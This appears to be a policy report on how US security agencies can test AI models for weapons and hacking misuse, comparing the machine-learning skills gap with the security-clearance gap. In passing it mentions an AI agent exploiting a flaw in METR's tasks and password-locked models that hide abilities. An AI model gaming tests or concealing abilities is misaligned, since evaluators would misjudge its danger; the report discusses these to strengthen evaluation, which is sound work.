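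Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam told ITPro that the two statements address different questions. Attackers may be unable to break well-built encryption today but still be collecting encrypted data to read later. If he is right, the statements are consistent, but outsiders cannot check either one. The Paypers (2026) notes that the joint statement does not identify the affected systems, and an official declined to tell the Wall Street Journal which companies had made the disclosures (carried by Hindustan Times as *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*). In WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*, Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had been briefed and called it "a big deal", but said he could not yet give all the details.

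Two days earlier, Anthropic had published a different cryptographic finding about the newer encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. Because that finding was public, a group of outside cryptographers could examine it. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that they judged the threat largely hypothetical for now.

Joint work suits this kind of problem because the NSA's mathematicians can check a claimed attack on a cipher without knowing anything about language models. They would still need machine learning expertise to judge what else the model might discover with a larger budget, or whether a weaker model that criminals can already download could find the same attack. The companies know more about both questions, but they have a commercial interest in the answers.

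### When each side can check only half

In most of these arrangements, neither side can check the other's work. The NNSA cannot easily tell whether Anthropic tested a model hard enough, and Anthropic cannot tell whether the NNSA asked about the right things. Each may assume that the other did its part well, and a report from two respected organizations can look more reliable than either side's work justifies.

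The two sides can also misunderstand each other. A weapons physicist might read a model's answer to a classified question and mark it wrong, but an engineer needs to know why it was wrong. If the model chose the right method and made an arithmetic error, a calculator or a few more attempts would probably fix it, and the model is dangerous. If it misunderstood the physics, more attempts may not help. The physicist may not realise that the difference matters, and may not be allowed to explain the mistake to an engineer who lacks a clearance.

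Somebody who knew both fields would see the problem at once, but such people are scarce, according to the 2025 interviews. LawAI considers them valuable partly as translators, because specialists in two fields usually take far longer to develop a shared technical language than a crisis would allow. This is less of an obstacle for routine testing, since a physicist and an engineer who assess every new model together for two years should learn to understand each other quite well, as long as their employers keep them on the job.

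The company under test also supplies much of the expertise. Anthropic built the nuclear classifier, generated most of the test prompts and reported the score. The NNSA's checks on the labels were a real safeguard, but they could not show whether the test prompts were too easy. Relying on the developer is understandable because its engineers know the model best. But it is riskier when the company helps to elicit a model's abilities, because if the company makes only a moderate effort, the model will look safer than it is and the agency may never find out.

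Longer access lets outside testers see several versions of a system, which makes them more likely to notice when one does suspiciously badly. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving both institutes access to its systems at various stages of development. Such access helps only if the testers can recognise an odd result.

### Research centres as outside assessors

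In October 2026, the Federation of American Scientists raised the concern that Executive Order 14409 has the director of the NSA both help set the secret standard for dangerous hacking ability and decide which models meet it, so no technical experts outside the process can catch mistakes. It proposed that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres, which work mainly for the government under long-term agreements, as independent assessors. Its candidates include MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. The security agencies would still make the final decision, much as they do when the government approves cloud services for its own use.

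This would solve several of the problems above. The centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and many of their employees hold clearances, so test questions could be shared with them and stay secret. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. LawAI also thinks research centres are probably the government's most accessible source of AI security specialists in the near term.

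The Federation of American Scientists concedes that another assessor would take time and money, but considers both manageable because the centres already have contracts with the Defense Department. The money probably is manageable, but time is more of a problem because the government gets a covered model at most 30 days before other trusted partners do. If the NSA tested a model for three weeks before handing it over, the research centre would have little more than a week to find out whether the NSA had missed something. The agency and the centre would have to work at the same time, with separate copies of the model and preferably without comparing methods until they had finished.

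One could also reasonably object that the centres aren't fully independent, because they need the government's money, though not the developers'. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which would appoint the assessors, and the proposal counts the centres' existing relationships with the agencies as an advantage. A centre that depends on the department for most of its income may hesitate to tell one of the department's agencies that the agency has under-elicited a model. The risk would be smaller if the contract came from outside the department, or if the centre also had to send its findings to Congress.

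More seriously, the centres may not be able to do the work. Experience with AI and cybersecurity projects helps, but it is not the same as testing several generations of frontier models, and LawAI warns that the centres cannot provide enough specialists on their own. The government could check each candidate centre cheaply by giving it a model that UK AISI or CAISI has already tested thoroughly and comparing the scores.

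### What a competent customer needs

An agency that buys all its tests still has to be able to tell a good test from a bad one. That requires people who can do four relatively modest things, but not people who can build the best scaffold or run a training job on thousands of processors.

Agencies have to define the tests they order. A contract that only asks a company to test whether a model can help with a chemical attack leaves nearly every important choice to the contractor. A better contract would specify the attacker, require a version of the model without safeguards, set a minimum token budget and number of attempts, and state whether the tester should try fine-tuning.

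Agency staff have to read the transcripts as well as the score. Someone who has tested a few models can often see from a transcript that a model ran out of tokens, misunderstood the task or found the answer in a hidden file. The contract should therefore give the agency every transcript, plus the software and settings, instead of a summary. A weapons specialist should also read some of the transcripts alongside the engineer.

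To check a contractor's evaluation, an agency has to repeat part of it. With free software such as UK AISI's Inspect, two engineers could rerun a sample of the tasks with a different scaffold and a larger budget. If the score rises sharply, the contractor did not try hard enough. The agency can also test the contractor directly. Greenblatt and colleagues showed how to prepare a model that hides an ability until it sees a password, and an agency could give such a model to a contractor without saying what it was. The contractor would fail the test if it reported that the model lacked the ability.

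Finally, they have to know what they can't conclude from a result, and be senior enough to say so. If the score was still rising when the budget ran out, or the contractor tried only one round of fine-tuning, they have to stop the agency's leaders from taking the report as proof that the model is safe.

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how many people this takes. Three to five per agency is a plausible guess, provided they spend much of their time testing models, not just managing contracts. IFP estimates that each technical employee costs $350,000 a year, so five would cost $1.75 million a year. They would also need regular practice, perhaps through temporary postings at CAISI or UK AISI, because people who know how to run one generation of models can misjudge the next.

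Such a small team could not verify some claims, such as OpenAI's claim about the worst that fine-tuning could do to gpt-oss. But it could ask two separate teams to test the same model. If one team gets a much higher score and its transcripts show no cheating, the agency can take the higher score seriously without knowing exactly what the other team did wrong.

An agency can buy tests only for questions it can show to outsiders. If a question is too secret even for a cleared contractor, the agency's own staff have to get the best answer they can out of the model, which takes more skill than checking someone else's attempt.

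## Which gap is harder to close?

A government can close the machine learning gap by hiring AI model testers to work in a security agency, or by training the agency's existing staff. It can close the classified-knowledge gap by getting clearances for people who already test models, or by giving them a version of the classified information that they can read without one. One gap is harder to close than the other if closing it takes longer, costs more, or runs into more legal obstacles, or if the fix doesn't last as long.

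An engineer who leaves an AI company for the NSA also needs a clearance, so hiring from outside involves nearly every obstacle to clearing a tester at CAISI, plus recruitment. If agencies could only hire, the machine learning gap would plainly be harder to close. Training brings the two gaps closer in difficulty, because an NSA hacker or a weapons scientist who learns elicitation already has a clearance.

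### How long a clearance takes

Recent figures for how long a Top Secret clearance takes range from 60 to 243 days, mainly because they measure different things. The Performance Accountability Council, which oversees government vetting, reports the 60-day figure in its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics FY2026-Q3*. That figure covers only the background investigation, and only the fastest 90 per cent of cases. By that measure, the wait has fallen from 157 days. But the improvement may not last, because the backlog grew from 98,000 cases in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the third quarter of the financial year.

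Defence contractors' staff wait an average of 243 days for a Top Secret clearance: 20 for officials to open the case, 97 for the investigation and 126 for a decision. A Secret clearance takes 197 days. Both are official averages reported by ClearanceJobs, a trade site for cleared workers. Its *how long does it take to get a clearance q1 2026 update* (2026) gave an earlier Top Secret figure of 227 days, but that left out the slowest tenth of cases, so the two numbers don't show that the process has slowed down. Jones's *DCSA Processing Times*, a recruiter's blog post, cites an official figure of 205 days for the government as a whole.

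Clearance times at intelligence agencies are less certain. According to GAO, an inspector general examined data from seven intelligence organisations in 2023 and found that several had not recorded their clearance times accurately. Some intelligence requires a separate approval as well as a Top Secret clearance, and LawAI says that getting both takes at least six months and often closer to a year or more. Six to twelve months is a fair range for somebody who needs to see intelligence about attackers.

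The Performance Accountability Council estimates that about 80 per cent of workers can start work before the final decision, though only about half of agencies supplied recent data. Starting work doesn't necessarily give them access to secrets, however. Experts told LawAI that an interim clearance can save several months, but that some agencies restrict its holders so heavily that it is of little use.

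### The models that arrive in the meantime

AI models improve while a tester waits. If the wait is w months and time horizons double every d months, the length of task that models can complete grows by a factor of

2^(w/d).

Suppose the doubling time d is 4 months, slightly shorter than UK AISI's estimates of 4.2 months for software tasks and 4.7 for hacking. The horizon then grows by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, over a six-month wait and eightfold over twelve months. The average wait of 243 days is about eight months, or two doublings. If a model could handle two-hour tasks when the tester applied for clearance, its successor could handle eight-hour tasks by the time the clearance came through.

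The clearance times are reported figures, but the two-hour starting point is an illustration and the doubling time is an assumption. If the doubling time were 4.7 months, the horizon would grow by a factor of 3.3 over eight months instead of a factor of 4. An outside hire could face a longer delay, because LawAI says even the faster hiring routes usually take three to six months. If clearance began only after hiring was complete, the total would be 9 to 18 months, and the horizon would grow by a factor of 5 to 23. The two processes may overlap, however.

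Someone waiting for a clearance can keep testing models at CAISI or an AI company, and may be better at it by the end. But the government has to judge every model released in those eight months without a tester who can see the classified information.

Suppose the agency instead picks a cleared specialist who can already program and has her spend half her time learning elicitation. At 20 working days a month, she gets 80 days of practice in eight months. If a reasonably thorough assessment takes ten days, she can complete eight, probably on two or three generations of models. All of this is assumed, including that she has a good teacher, perhaps at CAISI or UK AISI. She would be useful well before the eight months were up, because she could run routine tests with Inspect while she learned.

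She also needs access to the newest models. If she lost it for three of the eight months, as could happen at an agency in the NSA's position this year, she would get only 50 days of practice. Even the full eight months would not teach her to judge how dangerous a rich attacker could make a model by fine-tuning it. An agency would get that expertise much sooner by clearing somebody who has already run large training jobs, though training is still the faster way to get a competent tester.

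### Federal pay and company pay

Ordinary federal salaries stop at $197,200 in 2026, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *General Grade Salary Table 2026-DFW*. An agency can ask to pay more for a critical post. The Office of Personnel Management's (OPM) *final regulations for critical position pay authority* raised the normal limit for these posts to $253,100, the top rate in OPM's *Salary Table No. 2026-EX*. OPM can now approve still higher pay without going to the president.

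AI companies pay far more than the government. Dagens' *OpenAI salaries revealed* reports that OpenAI offers research scientists base pay of $245,000 to $685,000, based on federal filings for foreign workers. The government's $253,100 limit lets it match only the bottom of that range, and OpenAI also pays in stock. Wilkins' *Your Jaw Will Hit the Floor* cites a Wall Street Journal finding that this stock pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, about six times the government limit.

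British pay has risen just as fast. IT之家's *OpenAI伦敦分部去年人均薪酬超230万英镑，堪比英超球星* (2026), a Chinese article relaying the Guardian's reporting, says that OpenAI's 110 staff in Britain received an average of about £2.3 million in salary and stock in 2025, up from £1.1 million the year before. Pay varied widely among staff, and researchers received the most.

If UK AISI paid each person £2.3 million a year, its annual funding of £66 million would cover 28 people and nothing else. Yet it has more than 100 technical staff, some of them from the leading companies. So a government can recruit good people for a small fraction of what they could earn elsewhere, at least if it offers interesting work and some influence. The NSA probably couldn't do as well on the same salaries, because its staff can rarely publish what they find.

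The American government can also pay more when it wants to. In May 2026 President Trump approved special pay for specialists in critical minerals and related investments. According to FEDmanager's *Federal Agencies Get Green Light for $400K Pay*, this allows salaries of up to $400,000 for as many as 400 posts. The Federal Register lists a government-wide limit of 800 critical-pay posts at any time, so the minerals posts could take up half. Five AI testers at $400,000 each would cost $2 million a year, a tiny fraction of the $9 billion requested for the intelligence agencies' chips. Even $253,100 is now below private pay for some exceptional skills, according to OPM's *critical pay critical talent and critical minerals*.

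Government pay may make it harder to keep people after training than to recruit them for it. A hacker with a security clearance who has spent a year learning to test frontier models becomes attractive to the companies that make them. The agency may then have to train a replacement.

Clearing a tester costs little by comparison. LawAI says a first Top Secret clearance costs the sponsoring agency more than $5,000. Clearing 20 CAISI employees would cost a little over $100,000, less than a third of what IFP thinks CAISI would spend on one technical employee in a year. Secure rooms and computers cost far more, but an agency needs them for a classified test no matter who runs it.

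### Citizenship, shares and drug use

Clearance rules exclude many of the people an agency might want to hire. Only US citizens can get a clearance, though an agency can sometimes arrange limited access for others. LawAI notes that immigrants make up a large share of the country's top AI talent. OpenAI hired more than 60 people from overseas in the last quarter of 2025, according to Dagens, despite a new $100,000 fee on visa applications.

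Past drug use can also disqualify people or deter them from applying. Most American states now allow some use of marijuana, but federal agencies apply their own standards. Experts told LawAI that some agencies tolerate almost no past use, while others may disregard use from several years ago. LawAI expects these standards to matter most in places such as Silicon Valley, where many machine learning specialists work.

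Share ownership causes a different problem, because a federal criminal law prohibits government employees from taking a substantial personal part in a matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances. An engineer with OpenAI shares would probably break this law by helping to decide whether an OpenAI model had crossed the NSA's threshold. The same engineer might also have a conflict of interest in judging a competitor's model, since delaying the competitor could raise the value of OpenAI's shares. Selling the shares would remove the conflict, but few people would give up stock worth millions for a few months in government.

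Agencies can partly work around this. They can designate people who will work no more than 130 days a year as "special government employees", who may keep drawing a salary from their usual employer but still can't judge matters in which they have a financial interest. Contractors' employees are mostly exempt from these rules, though agencies still have to manage the contractor's own conflicts of interest. Paying a research centre or an independent evaluator is therefore legally simpler than borrowing an engineer from OpenAI, but the outside staff would know OpenAI's models less well.

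The citizenship and drug rules affect both gaps equally, because they apply to anyone who needs a clearance. Share ownership mostly affects the machine learning gap, because an agency hiring from AI companies has to resolve conflicts of interest for each new hire. CAISI's staff are already government employees and should have resolved theirs when they joined.

### What a clearance does not open

A clearance lets someone see a secret only if they need it for their work, so a cleared tester at CAISI can't read everything the NSA knows about hostile hackers. The official in charge of each secret has to agree that the test requires it, and has good reason to refuse, since a leak might expose an informant or ruin a way of intercepting messages. More staff or a bigger vetting budget won't change the official's incentives, because the official would still be blamed for a leak and get little credit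 for a better AI test.

Moving between agencies can cause further delay. The Performance Accountability Council reports that defence bodies take up to two days to accept a worker whom another part of the Defense Department has already vetted. LawAI heard that transfers between agencies can take weeks or months, even when the new job needs no higher clearance. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, so its testers may face the longer wait when they work with the NSA.

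Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to correct. Google's Project Naptime could show that Meta had underestimated GPT-4 Turbo because Meta had published its test. If the test had been classified, only people with clearances and a need to see it could have found the error, and Google's vulnerability researchers might not have been among them. Testers who gain access to secrets therefore lose much of the outside criticism that made them good at testing. Training an agency's own staff doesn't avoid this, because their secret tests would be just as hard to check.

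### How long each fix lasts

According to LawAI, a contractor's employee generally keeps a clearance while they work for the same cleared company and need access, and they need a new one only after more than 24 months without access. If horizons double every four months, they grow 64-fold over those 24 months. Someone can therefore keep a clearance through a two-year break that would leave their practical knowledge of AI models badly out of date.

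Some of that knowledge goes out of date faster than the rest. Reading transcripts closely, distrusting a score of zero and checking whether a model has cheated are habits that should stay useful for years. Knowing which settings suit a particular model can become useless within months. Step-by-step prompting mattered a lot in 2023, but by 2026 evaluators needed to know about retained reasoning and compaction instead. A specialist who went back to weapons work for a year would probably remember the habits but need to relearn the settings.

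Secret knowledge also goes out of date, but at different rates. The physics of a nuclear weapon hardly changes, while a secret software flaw loses its value once the manufacturer fixes it. Intelligence about a hostile group's computers or staff may be out of date after a year. But a briefing is enough to update a tester who has a security clearance, whereas a security agency has to work regularly with each new generation of models to keep its machine learning skills current.

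This is the best reason to think the machine learning gap is harder to close. The delay in the clearance calculation happens once per tester, but an agency that stops practising suffers a similar loss every time it stops, and can't prevent it by planning ahead.

### Tech Force and the reserve corps

The US Tech Force is the main recent attempt to bring technical people into the American government. It offers two-year posts, mostly to early-career engineers, and first aimed to hire 1,000 people by the end of March 2026, according to Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for 'Tech Force' federal hiring initiative* (2025). Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026) reports that by May the program had hired 180 to 200 people, but only ten had started work. In November, Scott Kupor, the head of OPM, said about 500 were at work (FedScoop, *Scott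 Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers*, 2026).

Half the target, or 500 recruits, is more than earlier schemes hired. According to LawAI's *US Tech Force*, the Biden administration's AI Talent Surge hired about 250 people in a year, and the last class of the US Digital Corps, a programme for young technologists, had 70. However, Nextgov/FCW reports that the government pushed out almost 20,000 technology workers in 2025, so 500 recruits replace only about one in 40.

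For misuse testing, the kind of recruit matters more than the number. Tech Force pays $150,000 to $200,000, which is good pay for a recent graduate but won't attract an experienced AI researcher. Agencies want many of the recruits for other jobs, such as modernising the housing department's computers or detecting health insurance fraud. A young engineer could run standard tests in Inspect, but would probably need an experienced colleague to notice a misleading result. After an eight-month clearance and some training, the engineer would also have little time left in the two-year term.

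Tech Force also borrows managers on unpaid leave from technology companies. According to FedScoop's *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program*, the Justice Department has approved letting them keep stock they have earned but not yet received. This removes one of the biggest financial reasons for an AI company's employee to refuse a government job, but it makes the conflict of interest more obvious, since the manager still profits if the company does well. Only three or four managers were joining in May.

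LawAI has proposed a national AI reserve corps, which fits the testing problem better. Experts from companies, universities and non-profits would be vetted in advance, keep their ordinary jobs, train together, and serve for short periods when the government called them up. The eight-month wait for vetting would be over before anyone needed them. They would work on current models for the rest of the year, which would keep their machine learning skills up to date at no cost to the agency.

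LawAI designed the corps for emergencies, but it could also help with routine reviews. If only working days counted towards the 130-day limit, each reservist could take part in six 30-day reviews a year, since each review takes about 21 working days. Reservists from AI companies would still have to stay out of decisions that affected their shares, so university and non-profit researchers would be more useful than company engineers for these reviews. Like every other scheme that depends on clearances, the corps would also exclude non-citizens from classified work.

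### Would a grading guide be enough?

Perhaps almost no testers need to see the secrets. The NNSA turned part of its knowledge into a list of indicators that Anthropic's staff could use. An agency could similarly write a grading guide, or grade the answers itself and share only the results.

This works better for recognising a dangerous topic than for measuring ability. A guide detailed enough to tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one may contain most of the secret. Even verdicts without explanations reveal something. Suppose the secret is a whole number from 1 to 1,000, and a tester can ask whether a model's guess is too high. The tester can find the number in ten questions by halving the range each time, because 2^10 is 1,024.

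Elicitation makes the leak worse because it depends on feedback. A tester changes the prompt or the scaffold, gets a verdict on whether the answers improved, and tries again. With enough verdicts, the tester could learn the answer, and so could the model if the verdicts went into its context window.

An agency can avoid most of this by separating development from testing. Uncleared testers would use public tasks that need similar skills to find the best prompts and scaffold, then hand over the software. A cleared engineer would run it on the secret questions in a secure room and release only the overall score. But somebody in the secure room has to notice if a method that worked on the public tasks fails on the secret ones.

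So the objection holds up fairly well. Using a guide or a set of questions cuts the number of clearances from a whole testing team to perhaps one or two engineers per subject, at a few thousand dollars each. Some engineers still need clearance because a weapons specialist alone can't tell whether a model failed because it lacked knowledge or because the scaffold broke. The agency also has to write the guide or the questions, which takes scarce experts away from other work.

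### Could AI systems do the testing?

AI systems could also help the security agencies. Much of the work in elicitation is trying prompts and scaffolds and reading long transcripts, and AI models can do at least some of both. METR's automated scans for cheating are an early example. If an AI agent could also design the scaffold, an agency with a few competent engineers might get close to an expert team's results. The AI agent wouldn't need a background investigation, but the agency would have to run it on secure computers, where the newest chips are scarce.

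The agency would find it hard to tell whether the agent has done the job well. An agent trying to raise another model's score can exploit a flaw in the test, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tasks, and the agency would then overestimate the model. An agent that gives up too early would produce a low score that looks just like a real lack of ability. If the same company built both the agent and the model under test, the two may also share weaknesses, so the agent might overlook a method because neither is good at it.

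An agency could check the agent as it might check a contractor, using password-locked models, which hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. If the agent uncovers the hidden ability in all 20 models it receives, its miss rate on such models could still be as high as 14 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, since 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14. The check also provides little evidence about abilities that are harder to find than the ones the agency planted, and someone has to build new test models as the real ones improve.

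With automation, an agency would therefore need fewer machine learning staff to run tests, but about as many to judge whether the results made sense. People who can judge results are harder to find, and they usually learn by doing the routine work that the AI agent would take over. But software can spread quickly to every agency that has the computers for it, while there is no comparable shortcut for getting permission to see classified information. If AI agents become reliable at this work, the machine learning gap will probably shrink faster than the classified-knowledge gap.

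### Nuclear, biological and cyber misuse

For now the machine learning gap looks harder to close overall, because an agency has to keep closing it. Nuclear weapons are the exception, because most of the important knowledge is secret, will stay secret for decades, and can't easily be reconstructed by outsiders. The weapons laboratories already have the physicists, secure computers and some staff who train large models. Teaching a few of those staff elicitation is easier than persuading the government to release weapons data to a civilian institute, even to its cleared staff. The laboratory staff would need regular practice on unclassified tasks, and CAISI would be an obvious partner for that.

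In biology, university virologists can write most of a good test without classified information, and organisations such as SecureBio and Active Site already combine biology with AI testing. They mainly lack intelligence about who is trying to build a weapon and what hostile state programmes have learned. A few people with security clearances at CAISI or UK AISI could use that intelligence to choose better tasks and imagine more realistic attackers. Sharing intelligence with the testers makes more sense than building a full machine learning team inside a security agency, which would be much harder. It also isn't clear which American agency would house such a team, because none has been publicly ordered to run classified biological tests.

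For cyber misuse, it is less clear which gap is harder to close. Civilian testers can do a lot without secrets, as UK AISI's simulated network attacks suggest. Secrets matter mainly for well-defended networks and undisclosed software flaws, and they go out of date faster than nuclear secrets do. The NSA's hackers are also better placed than other security staff to learn elicitation. That might take them about a year, judging roughly by the time Project Naptime's security researchers spent working with language models.

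But hacking is also where token budgets and scaffolds have changed results the most, so an NSA team that fell behind would make larger mistakes than a biology team that did. The NSA can't leave the work entirely to CAISI, because the NSA's director has to decide which models cross the threshold. The agency needs enough machine learning skill of its own to question a score, and it will have to pay for that skill for as long as it makes those decisions.
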